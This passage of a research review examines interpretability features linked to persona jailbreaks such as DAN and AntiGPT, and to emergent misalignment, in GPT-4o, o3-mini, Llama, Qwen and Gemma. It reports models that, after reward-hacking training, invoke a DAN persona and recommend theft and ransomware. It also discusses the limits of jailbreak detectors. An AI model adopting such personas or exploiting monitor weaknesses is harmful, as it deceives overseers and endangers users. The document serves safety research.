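If the sample had this composition, the overall figure would still be the 0.93 that Wang and colleagues reported, and we could infer almost nothing from it about whether feature #10 responds more to persona jailbreaks than to other kinds.

Many ordinary prompts in the collection ask ChatGPT to play a role, so a score of 0.93 against them would still show that #10 is much more active when the requested character is transgressive than when it is not. For research on persona jailbreaks, this is arguably as useful as the comparison that Wang and colleagues intended. Calculating the AUROC separately for the prompts that Shen and colleagues marked as jailbreaks would settle the matter.

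### The labels and the peak

The question put to o3-mini counts a prompt as a persona jailbreak only if it describes a transgressive persona in detail. A short prompt that introduces an unrestricted AI in one sentence could therefore end up in the comparison group. A long prompt about an amoral character would easily qualify, and it would also contain many words about immorality. A feature that responded only to such words could therefore do well on this test.

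Wang and colleagues do not report checking o3-mini's labels against human judgements. Random labelling errors would make #10 look worse than it is, because they would mix the two groups. Other errors could make it look better than it is, for example if o3-mini labelled personas as transgressive because of swearing and #10 was also more active on swearing.

Using the peak activation makes sense when the character description is a small part of the prompt, since averaging over all the tokens would dilute its effect. But longer prompts tend to have higher peaks, because they have more tokens on which a high value can occur by chance. The jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection average 555 tokens, while an Alpaca instruction is often a sentence or two.

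This effect can be large. Suppose a feature's activity were random noise, unrelated to the text. If a jailbreak has 555 tokens and a harmless instruction has 20, the highest of the 575 values is equally likely to fall on any token, so the chance that it falls in the jailbreak is 555/575, or 0.97. This useless feature would score as well as #10 did against Alpaca.

In reality, an SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, and #10 clearly responds to content, so length probably explains much less of the 0.96 than this calculation suggests. The comparison within the jailbreak dataset is also less affected by length. Ordinary prompts there average about 370 tokens, and the same calculation gives 555/925, or 0.60, well below the published 0.93. The 0.93 is therefore stronger evidence than the 0.96 that #10 responds to the prompts' content. A comparison between prompts of equal length would remove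 the doubt about the 0.96, but Wang and colleagues did not report one.

The peak also doesn't indicate where in the prompt the feature was active. The feature might be highly active while the model reads a description of an evil character and inactive by the time the model starts to answer. The high peak would then show that the model recognised the character, but not that it adopted it, and the model could still refuse.

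### Why a high AUROC can produce many false alarms

An AUROC of 0.96 is not enough to show that a company could use #10 to catch persona jailbreaks as users type them. That also depends on how common the jailbreaks are, which the AUROC does not reflect.

Suppose a hypothetical service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are persona jailbreaks. If the peak scores of the jailbreaks and the other prompts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 would let the service set an alarm that catches 80% of the jailbreaks and goes off on 5% of the other prompts. Each day it would catch 800 jailbreaks and raise 49,950 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 63 would be correct.

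A stricter setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more jailbreaks. If the alarm went off on only 1% of the other prompts, it would catch 56% of the jailbreaks. That makes 560 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, or one correct alarm in 19. In a test with equal numbers of jailbreaks and other prompts, 94% of the alarms at the first setting would be correct, only because jailbreaks make up a much larger share of the prompts.

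The invented figures probably overstate how well the detector would work, because they assume that a service's other prompts resemble Alpaca's. Real users write crime fiction and quote abusive messages to ask how they should reply. Judging by the examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, #10 can be very active on such offensive passages, so many false alarms would involve people with legitimate reasons for writing them. A service could still use the feature to select prompts for a slower and more accurate check.

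### Whether the feature does anything during a jailbreak

Wang and colleagues found causal evidence that #10 affects misalignment. Adding it makes a normal GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it makes fine-tuned models less malicious. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a causal persona direction in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, although transplanting it into a related model made only 2.83% of answers misaligned.

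The evidence on jailbreak prompts is correlational. Feature #10 is more active on prompts that introduce a transgressive character. Wang and colleagues did not record whether GPT-4o complied with those prompts, so their test cannot show that jailbreaks succeed more often when the feature is more active, let alone that the feature causes them to succeed.

The missing experiment is to suppress #10 while GPT-4o processes a DAN-type prompt with a harmful request, and separately to suppress an unrelated feature as a control. Repeating it on jailbreaks without a persona would show whether any effect is specific to personas. Wang and colleagues suppressed #10 only in fine-tuned models. Two follow-ups from December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* and Dupre la Tour and Mossing's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*,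 do not test jailbreak prompts. The first covers features that become less active after fine-tuning.

Adding #10 barely increased the rate at which GPT-4o answered harmful requests, so subtracting it might change only the character's voice and leave the model complying more politely. But a persona prompt might weaken refusal through several features that depend on one another. In that case, removing one could restore refusal even though adding it alone had little effect.

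Feature #10 may also be the wrong feature to suppress. Wang and colleagues chose features to steer by how much their activity had changed after fine-tuning, testing the 1,000 with the largest increases and, in a separate analysis, the 1,000 with the largest decreases. A feature that matters for jailbreaks but hardly changes in fine-tuning would not have been on either list. Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI acknowledge that this method can miss the most influential features and propose one based on attribution instead.

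Attribution estimates how much a feature contributed to a particular answer. The exact method would be to reset the feature's projection to its average value, run the model again and measure how much less likely the answer became. Doing this for two million features would take too long, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing approximate it for feature i at token t:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ)((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The gradient gₜ gives the change in the model's prediction error on the answer for a small change in the activation. Of the two factors in brackets, one measures how strongly the feature could affect the answer, and the other measures how far its projection is above average on this prompt. A feature scores highly only if both are large. For example, if the error falls by 0.2 for each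 unit of projection, and the projection is 3 units above average, the score is 0.6.

They tried the method on a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They used 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and looked for features that scored much higher on the misaligned answer. The top 100 features chosen this way included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 chosen by change in activity. The strongest feature was associated with provocative political rhetoric and increased misalignment by 53%. It also ranked first in a separate study of a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

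The method would suit persona jailbreaks well, because the same DAN-type prompt can produce compliance on one attempt and refusal on the next. Comparing such pairs of responses would reveal which features promote compliance, without assuming that #10 is among them. Steering could then test each candidate feature while the model responds to the prompt.

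## Sarcasm features, opposite answers and AntiGPT in model reasoning

If GPT-4o represents AntiGPT's reversed answers separately from villainy, it should have a feature for contradiction distinct from #10, the toxic persona feature. Four of the ten features that most strongly steered GPT-4o towards misalignment resemble an "opposite persona", though Wang and colleagues did not look for one specifically.

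### Sarcasm and bad advice

The researchers named these features after the passages on which each is most active:

- **#89, sarcastic advice:** long satirical passages that recommend unethical or reckless schemes.
- **#340, "what not to do":** sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. The tokens closest to its direction include "polar", "misuse" and "dishonest".
- **#31, sarcasm and satire:** sarcastic reported speech, with "fake" and "pretend" among the closest tokens.
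- **#55, sarcasm in fiction:** sarcastic remarks by fictional characters, often in fan fiction.

In real chatbot conversations, GPT-4o's features #89, #31 and #55 were most active where a user had told the chatbot to be sarcastic and on the answers that followed, so Wang and colleagues call them "sarcastic persona" features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes another such feature in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. Steering with it made 11.25% of the model's answers misaligned.

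A sarcastic speaker says the opposite of what they mean, so a sarcastic adviser and AntiGPT would often produce similar sentences. But sarcasm works only if the listener realizes the speaker doesn't mean the literal words, while AntiGPT has to contradict ChatGPT whether or not the result is funny. Of the four features, only #340 has a label that mentions opposites, and its passages are sarcastic too.

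### How similar the features are

Wang and colleagues compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| | #10 | #89 | #340 | #31 | #55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #10 toxic persona | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| #89 sarcastic advice | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
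| #340 "what not to do" | 0.09 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| #31 sarcasm and satire | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| #55 sarcasm in fiction | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The four sarcasm features have an average similarity of 0.25 to one another and 0.11 to the toxic persona feature (#10). For comparison, two random directions in a space with 4,096 axes, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, typically have a similarity within about 0.016 of zero. The sarcasm features therefore overlap somewhat, although even the closest pair, #89 and #340, are about 70 degrees apart. The feature for sarcasm in fiction is almost at right angles to the toxic persona feature.

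This is decent evidence that GPT-4o represents sarcasm and villainy separately. It is weaker evidence that a prompt will activate only one of them, because two features at right angles can both be active on the same text. A jailbreak that describes a foul-mouthed, mocking AI might well activate both #10 and #31.

### What each feature does to the answers

Steering with each feature in turn gave a different pattern of bad behaviour, which Wang and colleagues call a misalignment profile. The figures are percentages.

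| Behaviour | GPT-4o | #10 | #89 | #340 | #31 | #55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 0 | 57 | 43 | 15 | 38 | 23 |
| Recommending illegal acts | 0 | 54 | 76 | 30 | 43 | 78 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| Making up facts it could not know | 0 | 16 | 38 | 11 | 81 | 71 |
| Satirical or absurd answers | 1 | 1 | 18 | 10 | 39 | 59 |
| Answering harmful requests | 10 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 38 | 22 |

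Unlike #10, the satire feature #31 made GPT-4o get facts wrong. It also produced many illegal recommendations, so the two features don't cleanly separate harmful advice from factual error. More surprisingly, the rate of factual error stayed at zero for #89, the bad-advice feature, which is possible because advice can be bad without containing false statements.

The columns are not strictly comparable because the steering strength differed between features. The grading instructions for the overall score exclude obvious satire but count a harmful answer as evil even if the model seems to be joking, so some of the 43% for #89 may be sarcasm that a human reader would recognise.

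Fine-tuned models show a similar link between these features and tone. Obviously wrong advice on mathematics, science, health and car maintenance tended to activate #31 and #55, and models trained on it gave satirical or absurd answers 4% to 14% of the time. Subtly wrong advice on the same subjects tended to activate #249, a feature for understatement, and models trained on it gave such answers at most 3% of the time.

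### Do the profiles match DAN and AntiGPT?

Feature #10 may correspond to DAN and the sarcasm features to AntiGPT, since playing DAN, like steering with #10, need not make a model wrong about facts, while AntiGPT and #31 both lead it to say false things. This pairing is an inference, because Wang and colleagues ran their jailbreak test only on #10 and did not report how active the sarcasm features are on either kind of prompt.

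The match with AntiGPT is also loose. On true-or-false questions, a model that works out each answer and reverses it would get nearly all of them wrong, while one that guesses would get about half wrong. An error rate of 22% on GPT-4o's more open-ended questions is far from systematic reversal. Together with the 81% rate of made-up facts, it suggests that #31 makes the model careless about truth. Feature #340, whose label best fits AntiGPT, produced even fewer errors.

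Wang and colleagues also ranked the features using the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 test questions. Feature #31 came 45th, #55 47th, #10 58th and #89 73rd, but #340 ("what not to do") came only 795th. If models learned to give wrong answers mainly by reversing right ones, #340 should have ranked higher. This is further evidence against that explanation, but it is weak because it assumes that #340's label is accurate.

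A reversal feature may still exist outside the list. The search kept features that made GPT-4o malicious, so a feature that turned "yes" into "no" might have been left out. AntiGPT might not need a persona feature, since a model that can supply antonyms already has some way of reversing a statement. A direct test would be to ask harmless factual questions under DAN, AntiGPT and sarcastic prompts of similar length and look for features that are active only when the answers are reversed. Suppressing those features should then restore the correct answers.

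### AntiGPT and DAN in o3-mini's reasoning

The name AntiGPT appears in a different experiment by the same researchers. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Wang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on code, health, legal advice and car maintenance. A grader built on OpenAI's o1 gave higher scores for less accurate advice or less secure code. In comparison runs, it rewarded accuracy and security instead. The researchers repeated the experiment with a "helpful-only" o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained without safety data.

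Both versions started with a misalignment score of 0%, and rewarding wrong answers raised it in many of the runs, more so in the helpful-only version. The model received only a score for each answer it wrote, with no example answers to imitate, so it could not have copied a persona from the training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have activated a representation of misalignment that the model already had.

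Training on wrong answers also changed the model's chains of thought. The original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After the training, it sometimes named another persona, including "AntiGPT", "DAN", an "edgy persona" and a "bad boy persona". To measure how often this happened, the researchers used another o3-mini to check each chain of thought for references to any persona other than ChatGPT.

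Models rewarded for wrong advice were substantially more likely to name another persona in their chains of thought than models rewarded for correct advice. Across all the models on the graph, roughly 3% to 8% of chains named one. The count does not distinguish between AntiGPT, DAN and harmless characters.

In one published example, a user asks the helpful-only model, after its training on insecure code, for ten quick ways to make money. In its chain of thought, the model first lists legal ideas such as babysitting and writes several times that illegal ones are off limits. It then cites a supposed exception in the policy and proposes to portray ChatGPT as DAN. Its final answer recommends theft, phishing and ransomware. The user had not mentioned DAN or asked for anything illegal.

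OpenAI describes such cases as the model occasionally "misremembering" its role, which suggests that the model first takes itself to be DAN and then behaves accordingly. But the order could be reversed. Training made harmful answers more likely, and the model had presumably seen online text about DAN and AntiGPT, so it may have used a familiar name for an AI that gives such answers. In the money example, DAN appears in the reasoning only after an excuse.

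Wang and colleagues report how often each model named a persona in its chain of thought, but not whether those chains were the ones that ended in harmful answers. Even a strong correlation would not show that naming the persona caused the answer. A better test would be to delete the mention of DAN, let the model continue from there and check whether the answer changes. A second test would be to look for a feature like #10 or #340 in o3-mini and check whether it becomes active before the name appears. The SAE results cannot answer these questions because they come from GPT-4o, which does not write a chain of thought. The name "AntiGPT" is also not evidence that a model worked out the right answer and then reversed it, since a model can use the name without doing so.

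### The Waluigi effect

In an influential post from early 2023, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo argued that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. This would explain why a model trained to be ChatGPT might turn into AntiGPT. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. The idea was circulating slightly earlier, as Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect (Artificial Intelligence)* records a Twitter thread of 21 February 2023 that called DAN ChatGPT's shadow-self. *Waluigi Effect*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where Nardo posted, counts DAN and most other chatbot jailbreaks as examples.

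Part of the argument is that describing a polite, honest, obedient assistant also specifies most of its opposite, because each trait only has to be reversed. Fiction strengthens the association, since characters in stories often rebel against strict rules, and those who seem good often turn out to have been evil all along. A model trained on such stories may treat a list of prohibitions as a sign that someone will break them.

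The other part is about evidence. A bad character can pretend to be good, so a polite answer does not rule it out. But a good character has little reason to be openly hostile, so one hostile answer almost rules it out. Nardo concluded that in a long conversation, the model would eventually settle into the bad character, and cited conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot became rude and stayed that way.

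A commenter on the post showed with a small example why this does not follow. Suppose Luigi always outputs A, Waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the model starts out giving each character a probability of one half. After n outputs of A, the probability of Waluigi is:

P(Waluigi | n A's) = (½)ⁿ / (1 + (½)ⁿ) = 1/(2ⁿ + 1)

Suppose a model is equally likely to be playing a good character, which always answers A, or a bad one, which answers A or B with equal probability. After ten A's, the probability that it is playing the bad character is 1/1,025. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of a good character, and the chance of ever seeing a B is only one half, even in an endless conversation.

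Another commenter pointed out that a real model can use only a limited amount of text. If it uses only the last ten outputs, the probability of Waluigi can never fall below 1/1,025. The chance of a B then stays at 1/2,050 per output, so one will eventually appear, after about 2,050 more outputs on average. If Waluigi never goes back to A after the first B, the model is stuck. Nardo accepted that the collapse is not inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

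In a persona jailbreak, the user describes a character who breaks the rules, so the prompt already contains the evidence that an accidental B would provide. In the toy model, a single B is enough to eliminate Luigi. This explains why a persona prompt could work, but so does the simpler idea that models can play any character they have read about. The argument goes beyond that idea by claiming that training the good character makes the bad one easier to bring out.

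*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply to Nardo, doubts this for simple properties when both the property and its opposite are already in the training data. For example, the text included rude people before anyone trained a chatbot to be polite. The GPT-4o results fit this objection in one respect, because Wang and colleagues' SAE learned feature #10 from the base model. Post-training therefore did not create the feature, though it could have made it easier to activate.

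The helpful-only models allow a better test of Nardo's claim. If training a model to be harmless made the opposite behavior easier to elicit, models with safety training should turn malicious more easily than models without it. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers, safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned the model became. In the o3-mini experiment, the safety-trained model became less misaligned than the helpful-only one, the reverse of the prediction. Both experiments used further training, though, and a prompt might work differently. The helpful-only models had also been trained as assistants, so a full test would need a comparison with base models.

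The opposite character doesn't seem especially hard to leave. One commenter used a jailbreak to get a harmful answer from ChatGPT, but the normal Assistant returned at the next request, and DAN users complained of the same thing. Fine-tuning can also undo misalignment quickly. OpenAI reports that training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment back to 0%.

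Wang and colleagues found that after training on bad advice, the activity of feature #−1, which they call the "assistant persona" feature, fell more than any other feature's. Adding it to the misaligned models cut misalignment to 1% or less in every one. Subtracting it from the original GPT-4o made the answers creative, abstract and whimsical rather than malicious, which is the strongest evidence that malice is not the exact opposite of the Assistant. Lu and colleagues similarly found that steering open-weight models strongly away from the Assistant often led to a theatrical way of speaking.

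The model therefore seems to have many alternatives to the Assistant persona, and most are not its malicious opposite. A prompt that only told the model to stop being ChatGPT could produce a poet as easily as a criminal, so a jailbreak author who wants a malicious persona has reason to describe one.

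## Jailbreak-persona features in open-weight models and their sources in training text

OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat Wang and colleagues' experiments, but they can look for similar features in open-weight models. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) found such features in two small models, including one for DAN and a separate one for AntiGPT. They did the work in May 2025 on a fellowship programme at Anthropic and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's study. They published their sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and readers can look up individual Llama features on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* pages.

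### Separate features for DAN and AntiGPT

Arditi and Chen trained SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The SAEs' training text was about 70% pre-training text, 30% chatbot conversations, and 0.5% text of the kind that causes emergent misalignment.

They then fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and recorded its activations at the last token before the answer begins. With δ for the average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before, each feature i received the score

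sᵢ = cos(δ, dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. They kept the 200 features with the highest scores and picked ten per model by hand, with the help of descriptions written by Anthropic's Claude.

Llama's feature #87027 is most active on DAN prompts that ask for an evil character. When Arditi and Chen steered Llama with this feature and offered it one wish, the model's answer was a nuclear meltdown. Feature #33274 is most active on AntiGPT prompts, and more generally on text about opposites and antonyms. It is the kind of reversal feature that the GPT-4o search might have missed.

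Feature #33274 may not represent a character. Its activity on antonyms suggests that it represents a general concept of opposition, which AntiGPT prompts happen to use. Arditi and Chen published no answers steered with the feature, so it is also unclear whether it makes Llama reverse its usual answers. GPT-4o may separate a character from the concept of opposition less clearly. Wang and colleagues printed three chatbot conversations that strongly activated their sarcastic-advice feature, #89, and in two of them the chatbot gives the opposite of a good answer.

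The ten Qwen features include sarcasm, sadism and fictional villains such as Sauron, but no jailbreak prompts.

To test whether the features have any effect, Arditi and Chen steered with each one while the model answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet. The test is easy to run but crude, since a feature that only made the model more likely to answer "A" would also change the score. They also set all ten features to zero in each misaligned model. This reduced misalignment considerably but did not eliminate it, and because they removed all ten together, the result does not show which ones mattered.

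Many of the features also became more active after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though less so. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who guessed, with very low confidence, that chat models normally suppress these features strongly and that any further training weakens that suppression a little. The features were fairly stable across fine-tuning runs with three random seeds. All ten Llama features and five of the ten Qwen features were in the top 200 every time.

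They also trained a Llama SAE on pre-training text alone, and it revealed fewer misalignment-related features than SAEs trained with chatbot conversations. This preliminary comparison suggests that OpenAI's SAE, which used only pre-training text, could have missed some relevant features in GPT-4o.

### Good advice as a control

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn extended the search to four models. They used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen, and Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

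They used Wang and colleagues' method of comparing feature activity, but compared two copies of each model, one fine-tuned on harmful answers and the other on good answers in the same subject.

Suppose a feature's average activity is 1 in the original model, 2.5 in a copy trained on good medical advice and 3 in a copy trained on bad medical advice. Activity in the bad-advice copy is 2 higher than in the original, but 1.5 of that comes from training on medical text of any kind. The remaining 0.5, which is the difference between the two copies, is specific to bad advice.

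The training examples covered medicine, law and security, with 5,400 for each subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers, and the harmful ones were only subtly harmful. To measure misalignment, Vetter and colleagues asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the 240 answers. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 16.67% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for those trained on good advice.

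Between 7% and 27% of the features changed at all. Most of the 200 that increased most had no obvious connection with misalignment and responded to things like the layout of a conversation. The rest fell into the same categories in all four models:

- **More active:** jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role play in which the model steps out of the Assistant role.
- **Less active:** refusal, safety advice, responses to people in crisis, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

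The second group resembles what OpenAI found in GPT-4o, where many of the features that lost activity concern answering questions and giving advice. Like the assistant persona feature, several of them repaired misaligned models when added back but did little harm when subtracted from a normal one. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and the misaligned persona features as active drivers of misalignment. Restoring lost features also reduced misalignment in the open models; for example, adding a Llama feature for claims to be an assistant cut it from 22.92% to 1.67% in the copy trained on bad medical advice.

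### Feature #16410 and its weaker relatives

Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidates per model and steered aligned models with each. They used the same 10% limit on incoherent answers as the GPT-4o study.

| Model | Candidates | Effective | Strongest feature | Misaligned, steering | Misaligned, fine-tuning (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | #16410, harmful jailbreak persona | 62.08% | 35.00% |
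| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | #101487, prescriptive gender morality | 35.00% | 27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | #130649, propagandistic praise | 24.58% | 27.08% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | #123426, Machiavellian strategist | 16.25% | 26.67% |

The clearest case is Gemma 3's feature #16410, which is active on attempts to put the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. The tokens closest to its direction include "immoral", "sinister" and "sadistic". Steering with it made 149 of 240 answers misaligned. Answers described the model as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, though some added that these were hypothetical. Subtracting #16410 from the misaligned copies cut their misalignment rates from 35% to 5.42% for medicine and from 27.08% to 6.25% for security, but only from 25.42% to 16.25% for law. Vetter and colleagues consider the feature similar to GPT-4o's #10.

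The other features that respond to jailbreaks or role play had much smaller effects:

| Feature | Most active on | Misaligned answers when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 #16410 | Requests for an uncensored or evil AI | 62.08% |
| Qwen #88910 | Role-play instructions, often for an unethical character | 15.83% |
| Qwen #69183 | Requests for an uncensored AI that labels its answers | 14.58% |
| Gemma 3 #15076 | Requests to ignore rules, ethics or filters | 12.08% |
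| Qwen #108425 | AIM prompts | 9.58% |
| Llama #87027 | DAN prompts, especially evil ones | 7.08% |

The tokens closest to Gemma 3 feature #15076 include "unrestricted" and "unfiltered", which express the freedom from rules without malice that DAN's author intended. This feature produced about a fifth as much misalignment as the other Gemma 3 feature, #16410. This fits the idea that a lack of limits and a wish to do harm are separate properties, and that the wish to do harm matters more for malicious answers to harmless questions.

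But Llama's #87027, which responds to evil versions of DAN, had the smallest effect of the six features, so a feature with an evil description does not necessarily have a strong effect. Arditi and Chen's nuclear meltdown was a vivid but atypical example of what steering with it can produce. None of the seven effective features in Gemma 2 concerns jailbreaks. The strongest include features for grandiose declarations of power and calls to collective action. Several open models have jailbreak-persona features, but Gemma 3 is the only one in which such a feature is the most effective way to cause misalignment.

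The table of strongest features also corrects a discrepancy between Vetter and colleagues' summary and their results by subject. The summary gives lower fine-tuning rates for Llama and Qwen, which makes steering look stronger than fine-tuning in Llama. Steering exceeded the highest fine-tuning rate only in the two Gemma models.

### How much the controls rule out

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from the same lists of features that had increased most. On average, these made 0.06% of answers misaligned in Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. The hand-picked candidates averaged 4.63% in Gemma 2, 2.22% in Llama and 3.28% in Qwen. Steering in general is therefore very unlikely to explain an effect as large as Qwen's 16.25%. They report no such averages for Gemma 3, where a single steering run took three to five hours, so the best-known result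 has no random control.

The candidates' averages are low because only 25 of the 126 (20%) caused misalignment. The researchers chose the candidates by reading descriptions that a language model had written from the passages that activated each feature most. They acknowledge that this method is subjective and can overlook features whose descriptions sound harmless. For example, the feature that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 was one for moralising about gender, which is not an obvious choice.

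As in GPT-4o, the size of a feature's increase did not predict its effect. Gemma 3's #16410 ranked only 87th, 120th and 92nd in the three subjects. A Gemma 2 feature for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth in all three, but steering with it made only 10.42% of answers misaligned. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that in other tasks, too, the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were often not the best for steering it.

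One possible reason is that detecting something in the input and producing it in the output are different functions. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) calculated two scores for features in two Gemma 2 models. The input score measures how well a feature's activity matches particular words in the text, and the output score measures how much steering with the feature makes its associated words more likely. Few features scored highly on both. A feature that only detects jailbreak prompts could be very active on them without affecting the answer.

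This explanation is incomplete, because Arad and colleagues found low scores of both kinds in the middle layers, where all the effective persona features in the Bonn study are. Their scores also concern single words, and a persona may work differently. Geometry may also matter. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours partly predicts how much steering it needs.

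The results may also depend on the fine-tuning method. Vetter and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and got 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA but only 0.3% when they updated all the weights. With bad medical advice, however, updating all the weights also produced about 22% misaligned answers. The Bonn results, which come from training on advice, are therefore less likely to depend on LoRA.

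Neither the work on GPT-4o nor the work on open-weight models includes a test of suppressing a feature while the model processes a jailbreak prompt. With open weights and public SAEs, anyone with enough computing power could now run this test.

### Web pages that activate the features

If the features exist before harmful fine-tuning, the models may have learned them from pre-training text. Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text responsible. The developers have not published the four models' pre-training data, so they substituted one million web pages from Dolma 3, an open collection, split equally among 24 topics. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activity over all tokens. Unlike a ranking by maximum activity, this favours pages that match the feature throughout over pages where a single word strongly activates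 it.

They then read the top pages for each feature and found three recurring kinds of material:

- **Villains.** These pages describe dark characters in fiction, role play and fan encyclopedias. Gemma 3's #16410 is the clearest example.
- **Domination and harm.** These include stories of coercion, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports of vigilantes who present violence as self-defence.
- **Ways of talking.** Sarcasm features respond to irony and mockery on almost any subject, and some jailbreak features respond to pages about getting round restrictions.

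The last group shows why deleting a topic would not easily remove the source of a feature. For some features, no single topic accounted for more than 10% of the top pages. The accounts of abuse complicate this further, since many people write them to condemn the abuse or warn others.

To check the ranking, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 top-ranked pages for one of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking had usually found text that strengthens the feature. This does not show which text the feature originally came from. A model could learn about villains from novels and later respond to fan encyclopedias because they describe similar characters.

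### Why villain stories did not produce a villain

Greater feature activity did not make the models malicious. Vetter and colleagues tested this with three features, including #16410. For each feature, they took the 50,000 pages on which it was most active, selected 1,000 readable ones with harmful content, and had a language model write a question that each page could answer. They then made two versions of the training data. In the first, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter from the page but kept its content and tone. In the second, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They also made both versions from random web pages.

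The table shows results for 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate tested. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers, then the percentage of incoherent ones.

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that activate the feature, tidied | 2.29 / 73.33 | 4.58 / 32.08 |
| Synthetic pairs based on such pages | 6.25 / 16.25 | 10.42 / 9.58 |
| Random pages | 3.75 / 66.25 | 1.67 / 37.08 |
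| Synthetic pairs based on random pages | 3.75 / 9.17 | 3.96 / 8.75 |

The first row slightly understates the problem, because an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned. About 8.6% of Gemma 2's coherent answers were misaligned (2.29 out of 26.67), roughly the same share as with synthetic pairs. But the share was 11% with random pages, so villainous content does not explain the misalignment. The model had mostly broken down, and some of its remaining coherent answers happened to be misaligned. With half as many pages and smaller training steps, both Gemma models stayed mostly coherent and gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time.

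The GPT-4o models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written data behaved similarly, with misalignment below 1% as long as they remained coherent. When the researchers had GPT-4o lightly rewrite four of the datasets, often almost imperceptibly, the resulting models were more coherent and less misaligned. Human wording therefore seems to disrupt a chat model whatever the text is about, perhaps because it differs so much from how the model writes.

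This explains the incoherence but not the effect of the synthetic pairs. The question-and-answer layout cannot be the whole reason, since the tidied pages had questions too. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character the model learned in pre-training to the Assistant's role, rather than teaching it a new one. If so, a user's question followed by a direct answer in a villain's voice is evidence about how the Assistant behaves, while a fan page about a villain only repeats what the model has already learned about villains.

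If this is right, a persona jailbreak temporarily creates the same link, because its prompt describes the AI answering the user as the villain.

Part of the effect may come from how the synthetic pairs were written. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to keep any dark tone and add no warnings, so it may have written more harmful advice than the pages contained. This could be why even pairs based on random pages made nearly 4% of answers misaligned. Vetter and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the content of the selected pages. That holds for Gemma 3, where random pages account for 3.96 of the 10.42 percentage points, but in Gemma 2 they account for more than half (3.75 of 6.25).

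The content of the pages makes some difference. Across both models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with selected pages as with random ones (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). The effect also transfers between models, since training Gemma 2 on synthetic pairs based on pages for Gemma 3's feature #16410 made as many as 10.83% of its answers misaligned. Researchers could separate the effect of format from that of wording by training on villainous answers to users' questions written by people. If those answers caused misalignment without incoherence, machine-written phrasing would not be necessary.

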